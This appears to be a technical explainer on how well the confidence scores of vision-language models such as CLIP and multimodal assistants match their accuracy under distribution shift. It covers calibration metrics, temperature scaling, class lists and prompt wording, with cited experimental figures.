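# Calibration of Vision-Language Models under Distribution Shift

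## What does it mean for a model that reads images to be calibrated?

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each made with confidence 0.8, of which about 80 should be correct. Calibration matters wherever somebody acts on the confidence. For example, if a hospital sends a scan to a doctor only when the model's confidence is low, no doctor will review the scans that the model gets wrong with high confidence.

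Vision-language models handle images and text together, and there are two main kinds. A contrastive model, the best known being OpenAI's CLIP, places images and captions in one vector space and labels an image by finding the closest caption. A multimodal assistant, such as GPT-4.1 or Qwen2.5-VL (both from 2025), is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in words. Either kind may receive images or questions unlike those its developers used to train, tune or check it. This mismatch is called distribution shift, and a model that was well calibrated before the shift may not be afterwards.

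### How CLIP arrives at a confidence

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has one network that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for text. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 pairs. Training raised the cosine similarity between the image and text vectors of true pairs and lowered it for all the mismatched pairs in the batch. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way.

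Nothing in this procedure involves a fixed set of categories, so the user can supply them afterwards. In zero-shot classification the user writes a class list, say "cat", "fox" and "lynx", and puts each name into a prompt template such as "a photo of a". The text network turns each phrase into a vector, the image network turns the picture into another, and CLIP computes the cosine similarity s between the picture and every phrase. It then divides the similarities by a small number τ, the temperature, and converts them into probabilities with the softmax function. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *C-TPT*, write the probability of class i as:

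p(i) = exp(sᵢ / τ) / [exp(s₁ / τ) + exp(s₂ / τ) + … + exp(s_N / τ)], with τ = 0.01

The class with the largest probability is the answer, and that probability is the confidence.

Suppose the similarities are 0.28 for "cat", 0.26 for "fox" and 0.22 for "lynx". Dividing them by a temperature of 0.01 gives 28, 26 and 22, which the softmax turns into probabilities of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002. With a temperature of 1, the probabilities would be 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32. The temperature doesn't change the order of the classes, but it largely determines the model's confidence.

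Radford and colleagues let training adjust that temperature along with everything else, but capped the multiplier at 100 (a temperature of 0.01) because training became unstable without the cap. The temperature does the most to set CLIP's confidence, yet it is a by-product of training CLIP to match captions to images in batches of 32,768. Nobody chose it to make the probabilities over a list of ten animals agree with CLIP's accuracy on those animals. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that CLIP was well calibrated for its accuracy on ordinary photographs, but its training did not guarantee this.

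The formula has another consequence. The probabilities must add up to 1 over the class list, which leaves no share for "none of these".

### How an assistant arrives at one

An assistant generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the question and the text so far, and picks one. It doesn't produce a list of candidate answers with a probability for each, so a researcher who wants a confidence score for an answer has to construct one.

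One way to measure a model's confidence is to use its token probabilities. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, averages the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. If "golden" has probability 0.70 and "retriever" 0.98, the confidence is 0.84. Multiplying the two would give the probability of the whole phrase, 0.69, but products shrink as answers get longer. Both measures depend on wording as well as belief, so a model that splits its probability between "sofa" and "couch" gets a low score even though both words may be right.

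Many commercial systems return only text, so the usual way to get a confidence estimate is to prompt the model for an answer and a number from 0 to 100. Papers call this number verbalized confidence. The model generates it by predicting tokens, as it does any other text, and a "90" need not match the probabilities the model assigned to its answer.

A researcher can also ask the assistant the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. If seven of the ten answers are the same, the confidence is 0.7. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists sampling as one of the standard families of methods. Sampling multiplies the compute needed, and an assistant that makes the same mistake all ten times gets a confidence of 1.0.

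The three signals can disagree about the same answer, so a claim that an assistant "is calibrated" means little unless the reader knows which signal the researchers measured.

### Scoring the match

Guo and colleagues call a model perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1, a fraction p of the answers it gives with confidence p are correct. This definition covers only the answer the model chose. Minderer and colleagues also give a stricter definition, which applies the same condition to the probability the model assigns to each class, but most studies use the weaker one.

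A reliability diagram shows how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It groups answers by confidence and plots the accuracy of each group against its confidence. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence.

The expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number. It takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, ignores the sign, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the answers:

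ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy of group − confidence of group|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its confidence is 0.9, and 45 of those answers are right, an accuracy of 0.75. On the other 40 its confidence is 0.6, and 26 are right, an accuracy of 0.65. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 and 5 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points. The model is overconfident in the first group and slightly underconfident in the second, but the ECE doesn't show this because it uses only the size of each gap.

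A more serious problem is that ECE can be 0 even when a model's confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. The model here got 71 of 100 answers right. If it had reported a confidence of 0.71 on every question, all its answers would fall into one group with an accuracy of 0.71, and the ECE would be 0. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) notes that a model can always score perfectly by returning the overall frequencies and ignoring the input. Ferdous found a similar case, a small assistant whose stated confidence barely changed from one set of images to the next.

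Error-detection AUROC reveals this problem. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means confidence separates right from wrong completely, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A constant confidence of 0.71 scores exactly 0.5. The original model scores 0.56, which is poor but above chance.

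The Brier score responds to both faults. In its simplest form, it is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. The version in Ovadia and colleagues includes the probabilities of all classes. The table applies the three measures to the same 100 answers, and its third row shows a model whose two confidence levels have been corrected to match the true accuracies.

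| Confidence on the two groups | ECE (points) | Error-detection AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.60 | 11 | 0.56 | 0.2180 |
| 0.71 throughout | 0 | 0.50 | 0.2059 |
| 0.75 and 0.65 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.2035 |

The corrected model beats both others only on the Brier score. However, most of each Brier score reflects how hard the questions were. A model that is right 71% of the time, and whose confidence does not separate its right answers from its wrong ones, will score 0.2059 at best. Brier scores from tests of different difficulty are therefore hard to compare, which is one reason to report ECE and AUROC side by side.

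ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. If the example had put all 100 answers in one group, the average confidence would have been 0.78 and the accuracy 0.71. The ECE would have dropped from 11 points to 7 because the overconfident and underconfident answers would have partly cancelled out. Very small groups tend to raise the ECE. A perfectly calibrated model that gives ten answers at 0.7 will get exactly seven right only about a quarter of the time, and every other outcome adds to the measured error. Xuan and colleagues use 10 groups, Guo and colleagues use 15, and Minderer and colleagues use 100. Minderer's team showed that this choice can reverse the apparent relation between accuracy and calibration, so a difference of a point or two in ECE between papers may not reflect a real difference in calibration.

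### Temperature scaling, and why it may not travel

The standard way to correct miscalibration is temperature scaling, which divides all of a trained model's scores by a single number T before the softmax. T is chosen to give the right answers the highest probability on a set of labelled examples. Confidence falls if T is above 1 and rises if it is below 1, but the predicted class stays the same, so accuracy does not change. For CLIP, this means replacing its learned temperature of 0.01 with a better-calibrated value.

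Temperature scaling works well for such a small change. In 2017, Guo and colleagues tested it on image classifiers of the time. It cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5 points to 1.3 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and the ECE of another network from 6.3 points to 2.0 on the larger ImageNet benchmark.

They also assumed that the fitting examples come from the same distribution as the data the model will later be used on. The fitted T corrects the average over- or underconfidence on the fitting data and reflects no other data. Ovadia and colleagues applied blur, noise and other distortions at five strengths to the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The ECE of temperature-scaled classifiers stayed low under weak distortion but rose steeply as the distortion grew. The scaled models still did better than unscaled ones.

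The correction can make an assistant's calibration worse. Ferdous fitted a temperature on clean food photographs, where the assistant was right almost every time and a confidence of around 0.9 was, if anything, too low. The fit gave T = 0.5, which turns a yes-or-no confidence of 0.9 into 0.99, and the ECE on clean photographs fell from 9.0 points to 0.2. In severe low light, most of the answers were wrong, so confidence needed to come down. The same T raised it, and the ECE rose from 65.0 points to 75.6. The test was small, with a 2-billion-parameter assistant and about 100 photographs per condition, but the direction of the error follows from the arithmetic, because a T below 1 raises confidence.

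### What can shift

In an image shift, the classes or questions stay the same and the pictures change. The change may be one of domain, as when a model that developers checked on photographs has to label pencil drawings, or one of quality, as when the camera shakes or the light fails. Most tests of image shift start from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes on which researchers have compared classifiers for more than a decade, and use one of five variants:

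- Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built ImageNet-V2 from 10,000 new photographs by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could, and classifiers still lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy on it.
- ImageNet-R is a set of 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, which Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected mainly from Flickr.
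- ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 unaltered photographs that Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, selected because a standard classifier, ResNet-50, got them wrong.
- For ImageNet-Sketch, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, gathered 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes.
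- Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of damage, among them noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity.

All five date from before CLIP and were designed with ImageNet-trained classifiers in mind. ImageNet's annotators were told to leave out paintings and drawings, so a cartoon lighthouse is unfamiliar to such a classifier. CLIP learned from captioned images across the web, where cartoons are common. ImageNet-R is therefore a new test set for untuned CLIP, but it may not differ much from the training data. It does differ from the tuning data of a CLIP model later tuned on ImageNet photographs. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A also cover only 200 classes, and researchers usually shorten the class list to match, so a change in confidence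 between ImageNet and either of them can come from the shorter list as well as from the images.

A class shift changes which classes the model must tell apart. Suppose someone tunes CLIP on fifty breeds of dog and then gives it a list of orchids to choose from. The pictures may be as sharp and ordinary as before, but the text vectors are new, so there is no particular reason to expect confidence fitted to the dogs to be right for the orchids. In a harsher version, the right class is missing from the list. ImageNet-O, which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues published along with ImageNet-A, tests this with 2,000 images of things outside the classifier's 1,000 classes, such as a Tyrannosaurus when the classes include Triceratops but not Tyrannosaurus. Every label the classifier can give is wrong, so it should give low confidence to whichever one it picks.

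Assistants may also be asked questions that the image cannot answer, such as what is inside a closed suitcase, even when the picture is clear and the words are familiar. Unlike CLIP, an assistant can abstain, either by saying that it cannot tell or by choosing an option to that effect. Abstention complicates the scoring because a declined question has no right or wrong answer to compare with a confidence. On their test of factual questions, Xuan and colleagues computed ECE only over the questions an assistant attempted, so an assistant that declines its hardest questions can lower its ECE without changing its confidence in the answers it does give.

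## Is CLIP calibrated before it is tuned?

Minderer and colleagues (2021) judged CLIP's calibration favourably by comparing it with that of other image classifiers. They plotted ECE against error rate for a large collection of classifiers on ImageNet and four of its shifted variants. The other classifiers had all been trained on ImageNet's training images, while CLIP was given only the class names. CLIP was well calibrated compared with classifiers of similar accuracy, but its ECE could still have been several percentage points.

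The conclusion was also based on only two CLIP models, both trained by OpenAI on its own image-text pairs. One used ResNet-50 (RN50), an older convolutional design, as its image network, and the other used ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. In ViT names, B and L mean base and large, and the number is the width in pixels of the squares into which the network cuts the picture.

### How much depends on the training data

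Other groups have since trained CLIP models on open datasets, chiefly LAION, a collection of image-text pairs from a public web crawl. In *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) compared 51 untuned CLIP models with 127 ImageNet classifiers. When they plotted ECE against accuracy, the OpenAI models and the LAION models tended to fall into separate clusters. Models trained on LAION-80M, a subset of 80 million pairs, were much worse calibrated than ordinary ImageNet classifiers. They concluded that the favourable finding of 2021 came mainly from models trained on OpenAI's data.

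*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024), by the same three researchers, extends the comparison to 84 untuned models. The table gives ECE in points, averaged over ImageNet-based test sets, most of them shifted. "After" means after temperature scaling on ImageNet photographs. The study rounds to whole points, so differences of one point mean little.

| Training data | ViT-B/16 before | ViT-B/16 after | ViT-L/14 before | ViT-L/14 after |
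|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 400 million pairs | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| LAION, 400 million | 13 | 5 | 17 | 6 |
| LAION, 2 billion | 13 | 5 | 11 | 4 |
| MetaCLIP, 400 million, filtered | 9 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| DFN, 2 billion, filtered | 12 | 7 | 7 | 4 |

More training data sometimes helps. Going from 400 million to 2 billion LAION pairs cut the larger model's calibration error from 17 points to 11 but did not help the smaller one. Levine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Calibration in the Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, used easier test images and found a drop at both sizes, from 6.7 points to 3.2 and from 6.3 to 4.7. Two RN50 models trained on much smaller datasets, Conceptual Captions and YFCC15M (about 15 million pairs), had far higher ECEs of almost 27 points. The old image network can't be the main reason, because OpenAI's own RN50 averages 5.6 points on a different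 and more varied set of tests.

OpenAI's 400 million pairs gave a lower ECE than LAION's 2 billion, so quantity does not explain the gap between them. Nor does filtering out poor image-text pairs, since filtering one version of CommonPool, another web collection, raised a ViT-B/16 model's accuracy from 43% to 53% but also raised its ECE from 6 points to 11. These comparisons are between finished models that may differ in more than their data, and we cannot tell from them which property of OpenAI's data keeps the error low.

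Temperature scaling removes most of the difference. The LAION models' error drops to between 4 and 6 points, level with that of OpenAI's models, which hardly changes. The LAION models' error therefore came mostly from the wrong overall level of confidence, which a single number could correct. Tu and colleagues found that, after scaling, untuned CLIP models were better calibrated than ImageNet classifiers of similar accuracy, on both ordinary and shifted images. They were also better calibrated than CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet.

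### OpenAI's models, one dataset at a time

Calibration error depends on the kind of image, and an average over ImageNet variants hides how much. Yoon and colleagues mainly studied tuning, but they first measured two untuned OpenAI models as a baseline, using the template "a photo of a". Their eleven datasets cover ImageNet, general objects, pets, cars, flowers, food, aircraft, scenes, human actions, textures and satellite images. They tested the four ImageNet variants separately.

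| Test images | ViT-B/16 accuracy (%) | ViT-B/16 ECE (points) | RN50 accuracy (%) | RN50 ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.7 | 2.1 | 58.1 | 2.1 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 60.8 | 3.0 | 51.4 | 3.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 74.0 | 3.6 | 56.0 | 2.1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.1 | 5.0 | 33.3 | 3.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 47.8 | 8.6 | 21.7 | 21.3 |
| Textures | 44.3 | 8.5 | 40.0 | 9.9 |
| Satellite images | 41.3 | 7.4 | 23.7 | 15.4 |
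| Average of the 11 datasets | 63.7 | 4.4 | 55.9 | 5.6 |

Cartoons and sketches do little harm to CLIP's calibration. RN50 classifies only a third of the sketches correctly, yet its ECE on them is 3.2 points, so its confidence must have fallen along with its accuracy. This may be because such pictures are fairly familiar to a model trained on web data. Calibration is worse on textures and satellite images, even though these are neither damaged nor stylised. A plausible reason is that people who caption pictures online seldom name a surface's texture or how the land in an aerial image is used. How much an image differs from ImageNet is therefore a poor guide to how much it differs from untuned CLIP's training data.

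ImageNet-A is a special case because its images were chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, so any other classifier that shares those mistakes will look overconfident. CLIP's RN50 uses a slightly modified version of the same network, which may be part of why it does so badly. If its calibration error of 21.3 points is all overconfidence, its average confidence was about 43%, while its accuracy was 22%. ViT-B/16's calibration error is less than half as large, but still four times its error on ImageNet.

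These baselines are reproducible. In *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (September 2026), Liang, Liang and colleagues measured the same ViT-B/16 on the same eleven datasets and got an average of 4.3 points, with 2.0 on ImageNet. They consider this good enough to use the untuned model's confidence as the target when repairing a tuned model.

### One temperature for many datasets

Levine and colleagues concluded the opposite in 2023, finding that CLIP is miscalibrated in ordinary zero-shot use. They also found a simple remedy. Temperature scaling normally needs labelled images from the task at hand, and people use CLIP largely to avoid collecting those. Levine and colleagues instead fitted a single T for each model on ImageNet, with one prompt template, and reused it for every other class list and template.

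To test this, they used a dataset of scenes with 397 classes and two datasets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 10 and 100 classes. The best T for a given model was nearly the same across datasets and templates, at around 1.55 for one model and 1.35 for another. A correction fitted to a softmax over ImageNet's 1,000 classes therefore roughly suited one over ten. Both values are above 1, so the models were overconfident. In the earlier example of the cat, fox and lynx, a T of 1.55 would lower the confidence in "cat" from 0.88 to 0.77.

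The fixed temperature lowered average ECE for all nine models tested. For a ViT-B/16 trained on 400 million LAION pairs, it fell from 6.3 points to 2.2. Fitting a separate temperature for each dataset lowered it to 0.9 but required labels from every dataset, whereas the fixed temperature needed no new labels. For the two RN50 models with ECE near 27 points, the fixed temperature lowered it to between 6 and 8, compared with about 3 for separate temperatures.

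Three datasets of ordinary photographs are a mild test of transfer. Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models*, put the idea under more strain. They took 35 models, including CLIP models from several sources, SigLIP and BLIP, and changed one thing at a time about the images used to fit the temperature:

- **Domain.** They fitted T on ImageNet photographs and tested on sketches, renditions and other shifted sets. The average ECE of the vision-language models fell to about 5 points. ImageNet classifiers given the same treatment ended up at about 15.
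- **Class list.** A temperature fitted on CIFAR-10's ten classes, or on the photographs in DomainNet, a collection with 345 classes, still cut the error on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.
- **Label level.** They fitted T with broad labels such as "spider" and tested with narrow ones such as "black widow", then did the reverse. Either way the ECE fell considerably, and it was only slightly higher than after fitting at the right level.
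- **Number of images.** The error stopped falling after 40 to 50 images, even for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, most of which cannot appear in a sample that small.

They also found that a temperature fitted with a single template worked for other templates, including ones written by a language model. It still helped somewhat if the class lists used for fitting and testing matched. A standard statistical measure of how different the fitting and test images looked predicted the remaining error only weakly by itself.

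These results differ from the usual experience with temperature scaling, which Ovadia and colleagues found to fail on heavily distorted images. A likely explanation is that an ordinary classifier is unusually accurate on the kind of data it was trained for, so a temperature fitted there suits a level of accuracy it won't reach on other data. Untuned CLIP has no such advantage on ImageNet, which is just one of many sets of web-like images it can be tested on.

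Another of their experiments suggests why fitting a single number, T, helps so much. They asked GPT-3 for descriptions of each class, had the image generator Stable Diffusion draw them, and fitted T on the drawings, so no human had to label anything. With one synthetic image per narrow class, the average ECE on four groups of sketches fell from 17 points to 7. Before scaling, the gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy was 16.5 points on average, almost the same as the ECE. ECE cannot be smaller than that gap, and the two are equal only if every group of answers with similar confidence errs in the same direction. Nearly all of the error was therefore general overconfidence or underconfidence, which a temperature can correct. The method worked less well on a group of living things, where the ECE fell from 22 points to 12.

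A shared temperature cannot remove an error that exists on one dataset but not on another. OpenAI's RN50 has a calibration error of 2.1 points on ImageNet, so a temperature fitted there should be close to 1 and leave the 21.3-point error on ImageNet-A almost unchanged. A temperature high enough for ImageNet-A would make the model underconfident on ImageNet. The larger comparison by Tu and colleagues supports this, since RN50 had an average ECE of 8 points both before and after scaling. Temperature scaling suits models that are overconfident everywhere, such as those trained on LAION, but does little for a model that is well calibrated on most images and badly calibrated on a few kinds.

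### Why the two verdicts can both hold

The 2021 and 2023 studies had no models in common. Minderer and colleagues tested two of OpenAI's models. Levine and colleagues tested nine models from OpenCLIP, an open-source project, all trained on LAION or the two much smaller datasets. Because training data affects ECE, the two groups were very unlikely to get similar results.

They also used different standards. Calling CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy compares it with other classifiers. Calling it miscalibrated means that its ECE is further above zero than one would like, and that a simple correction lowers it. The 2023 study counts a ViT-L/14 trained on 2 billion LAION pairs as miscalibrated with an ECE of 3.2 points, while Liang and colleagues describe OpenAI's ViT-B/16 as well calibrated with an average of 4.3 on a harder mix of datasets. The disagreement over such models is largely about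 what counts as well calibrated. But the errors are much larger for the RN50 models, at 27 points, and for the LAION models on shifted images, at 13 and 17 points, and somebody acting on the confidence of these models would be seriously misled.

Whether CLIP is calibrated therefore depends on which CLIP model is used and on which images. Models with the same image network can differ widely, since a ViT-B/16 can have an average ECE of 5 or 13 points depending on its training data. About fifty labelled images are enough to fit a temperature, but checking whether the remaining calibration error is 2 points or 6 takes many more, because small samples inflate ECE.

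### Newer contrastive models

OpenAI's original models are no longer the strongest of their kind. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports that its ViT-B/16 labels 78.2% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76.2% for the first SigLIP and 68.3% for OpenAI's CLIP at the same size.

SigLIP's training objective differs from CLIP's in a way that could affect confidence. It treats each image-caption pair separately, using a sigmoid function to turn the pair's score into a probability that they match, whereas CLIP's objective compares all the captions in a batch for each image. In principle, SigLIP can therefore give every name on the class list a low probability, which CLIP's softmax cannot do. However, the 35-model study converted all scores, including SigLIP's, with a softmax, so it did not use this option.

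Tang and Jacob (2025), in *Language as a Label*, argue that a single temperature suits SigLIP less well because nothing in its training makes classes compete. Their test is weak evidence about calibration, since it had 285 images of people sitting, standing or walking, and SigLIP scored barely above chance. Figures from Tu and colleagues are evidence against the argument. Scaling with a temperature fitted on ImageNet reduced a large SigLIP model's calibration error from 7 points to 4, and that of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 from 6 to 5. These numbers are for the first SigLIP, and a change in training data alone would be enough to make SigLIP 2 different.

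Higher accuracy does not guarantee better calibration. In the same comparison, the most accurate model was a large version of ViTamin, another successor to CLIP, which got 79% of answers right against 72% for OpenAI's ViT-L/14. Its ECE was 21 points, and scaling reduced it only to 17, so one temperature does not transfer easily to every contrastive model. Minderer and colleagues found that when a person reviews the low-confidence cases, the more accurate of two classifiers is usually the cheaper choice even if its calibration is worse. But the classifiers they compared differed in ECE by at most about 3 points. ViTamin's ECE is 15 points higher than ViT-L/14's before scaling and 12 points higher after it, and it is far from clear that 7 points of accuracy would make up for that.

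## How do the class list and the prompt wording set the confidence?

The user of a contrastive model writes the class names and the prompt wording around them. Changing either changes the confidence, even when the model and image stay the same.

Suppose CLIP compares a photograph of a leopard with the names "leopard", "jaguar" and "cheetah" and finds similarities of 0.28, 0.26 and 0.25. At the usual temperature of 0.01, its confidence in "leopard" is 84%. If the user adds the names of 97 other animals, each with a similarity of 0.22, the confidence falls to 70%, although the photograph's similarity to "leopard" has not changed.

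Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the winner's term shows why:

confidence = 1 / [1 + exp(−g₁ / τ) + exp(−g₂ / τ) + …]

Each g is the winner's lead over one of the other names. With τ = 0.01, a name 0.02 behind the winner adds 0.14 to the sum in the brackets, and a name 0.06 behind adds only 0.0025. It takes about 55 of the more distant names to lower the confidence as much as one of the closer names does. Because the formula contains only the leads, the confidence would still be 84% if the photograph were a poor match for every name and all three similarities were 0.10 lower.

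### When the right class is missing

If "leopard" is removed from the original list of three, CLIP answers "jaguar", and its confidence in that name rises from 11% to 73%. The softmax redistributes the 84% that "leopard" had among the remaining names in proportion to their existing probabilities, and "jaguar" had most of the remainder. A missing class raises confidence in a wrong answer the most when one close relative stays on the list and the other names have little probability between them. On the list of 100 animals, removing "leopard" would leave "jaguar" with 32%.

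When an image's true class is missing from the list, every answer CLIP can give is wrong, so the ECE on a set of such images equals the average confidence. Temperature scaling can't lower that average below 1/N, where N is the number of classes on the list, because the largest of N probabilities is always at least 1/N. With two classes, CLIP's confidence is at least 50% for any image.

In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024), Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues tested how well a model's confidence indicates that the correct class is missing from its list. They ran CLIP and five other image-text models on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs twice, once with all 1,000 class names and once with each photograph's correct name removed. They then measured how well confidence separated the first run's correct answers from the second run's answers, which were all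 wrong. The AUROC was 0.80 for CLIP and 0.84 for LanguageBind, the best of the six.

Those values are well above chance, but too low for a reliable filter. A threshold that keeps 95% of CLIP's right answers also accepts about 69% of its second-round answers. A threshold strict enough to make 95% of the accepted answers right keeps only 3.4% of the right ones. The 3.4% is partly due to the high proportion of wrong answers in the test (50,000 wrong to 31,023 right), and would be higher for someone whose class list is seldom incomplete. The 69% does not depend on that proportion. Confidence was also worse at detecting missing classes than at detecting the models' ordinary mistakes.

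Raw similarity gave a worse warning than softmax confidence in all five models for which Miller and colleagues compared the two, with an AUROC of 0.72 for CLIP, even though the softmax hides how well the image matches the names overall. A likely reason is that some pictures and some names have higher similarities with everything, and comparing names cancels this out. SigLIP also had the problem, although its sigmoid can give every name a low probability. It scored 0.81, compared with 0.83 for ImageBind, a model of similar accuracy.

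They also tried two remedies that change the list. The first added decoys, strings of random letters such as "braxl", and treated any image that matched one as unknown. With 2,500 decoys, CLIP chose a decoy for about 30% of the images whose class was missing, but its accuracy on the full list fell from 62.1% to 57.3%. ImageBind chose a decoy for 54% of those images, and its accuracy fell by 8.4 points. In some models, the decoys caught mainly low-confidence errors, which a confidence threshold would have caught anyway.

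The second remedy was to make the list so long that nothing is missing. Miller and colleagues added names from WordNet, a database of English words, choosing relatives of the ImageNet classes but not their closest siblings. As the list grew, the models became less accurate and also worse at revealing when a class was missing. Ren, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into the Openness of CLIP*, had already found that accuracy falls as the vocabulary expands. They attributed this to competition among the text vectors, not to a failure to match images with their correct names. The longer list helped in the leopard example only because all 97 additions were distant. A real vocabulary also contains similar names, which models sometimes choose instead of the correct one.

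### Overlapping, broad and narrow names

If a class list contains both "truck" and "lorry", CLIP splits its probability between them, and neither can exceed 50% when the image is equally similar to both. The scoring determines whether this is a calibration error. If the test counts only "truck" as right and CLIP picks each word about equally often, 50% is the correct confidence. If the test accepts both words, CLIP is right almost every time, so 50% is badly underconfident. Users who treat the two names as the same answer can fix this by adding their probabilities.

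Similar class names sometimes reflect classes that are hard to tell apart. *SoC* (Fillioux, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) shows a satellite image of "annual crop land" that untuned CLIP labels "permanent crop land". The two names have similar text vectors, so CLIP gives them similar probabilities, and its confidence in the wrong answer stays low enough to be a useful warning.

Narrow classes produce many such close rivals, but they need not be badly calibrated, because accuracy falls along with confidence. Yoon and colleagues tested OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on 100 aircraft models and 100 everyday objects. It got 23.9% of the aircraft and 92.9% of the objects right, with similar ECEs of 5.1 and 5.5 points. Average confidence was therefore at most 29% on aircraft and at least 87% on objects. The pictures differed as well as the names, but confidence followed the difficulty of the task. This may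 be why Levine and colleagues could use one temperature for lists of 10 to 1,000 names, and why Tu and colleagues could fit one on broad labels and use it on narrow ones.

A user can also find CLIP's confidence in a broader class by adding the probabilities of narrower ones. On the 100-animal list, the probabilities of "leopard", "jaguar" and "cheetah" add up to 83%, which is CLIP's confidence that the animal is one of these three cats. Replacing the three names with "big cat" may give a different number, because CLIP would compute a new text vector and a new similarity, and its training doesn't force the result to match.

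### The words around the name

Changing the prompt template changes every text vector. Yoon and colleagues ran ViT-B/16 on Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 car models, with each of 80 templates that OpenAI had written for CLIP, from "a blurry photo of a" to "a tattoo of the". Many templates gave similar accuracy but clearly different ECEs. The team then extended the list to 320 templates and the test to eleven datasets, and found that ECE still varied among templates whose accuracy fell within the same one-percentage-point band.

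Liang and colleagues give more recent figures, from September 2026, for the same model on shifted images. The table shows averages over ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

| Template | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| a bad photo of a | 58.6 | 4.5 |
| a blurry photo of a | 57.7 | 4.9 |
| a good photo of a | 57.7 | 4.7 |
| a low contrast photo of a | 57.6 | 5.2 |
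| a photo of a | 57.2 | 5.0 |
| a high contrast photo of a | 56.4 | 5.5 |
| a photo of a small | 56.3 | 4.2 |
| a black and white photo of a | 55.5 | 6.5 |

The "high contrast" and "small" templates are almost equally accurate, yet their ECEs differ by 1.3 points. A template's meaning does not reliably predict its error. For example, "A black and white photo of a" has the highest error, even though one of the four test sets consists of black-and-white sketches. These differences are modest compared with those from training data, though averages over four test sets may hide larger effects on one of them.

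Tuning doesn't remove the effect of the wording. Fillioux and colleagues started two test-time prompt tuning methods from 18 templates, and the ECE on textures and aircraft still depended on the starting template.

### Text feature dispersion

The image vector is the same whatever the template, so Yoon and colleagues looked for the cause in the text vectors. They found that under badly calibrated templates the vectors of the class names lay close together. To measure this they defined text feature dispersion, the average distance of the class-name vectors t₁ … t_N from their common centre c:

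c = (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_N) / N

dispersion = (|t₁ − c| + |t₂ − c| + … + |t_N − c|) / N

For each dataset, they kept only the templates whose accuracy was within 3% of the best. Among these, templates with higher dispersion tended to have lower ECE. The correlation averaged −0.70 for RN50 and −0.76 for ViT-B/16, so dispersion accounts for roughly half of the variation in ECE among templates of similar accuracy.

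They suggest that overly descriptive templates outweigh the class name and keep the text vector from being close to its class. They plotted RN50's text vectors for a set of everyday objects in two dimensions. With "the nearest shape in this image is", a badly calibrated template, the vectors bunched together whatever the class. With well-calibrated templates such as "a" or "a toy", the vectors for the same class lay near each other across templates. The plot illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it, since reducing hundreds of dimensions to two can distort distances. It is also unclear why "a toy" would count as less descriptive than "there are … objects", which was among the badly calibrated templates.

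The correlation between dispersion and calibration holds only among templates already selected for accuracy, and that selection requires labelled images. Changing a template also moves the text vectors relative to the image vectors, so dispersion may accompany good calibration without causing it. Dispersion also depends on the class list, so its value for aircraft classes does little to predict its value for household objects.

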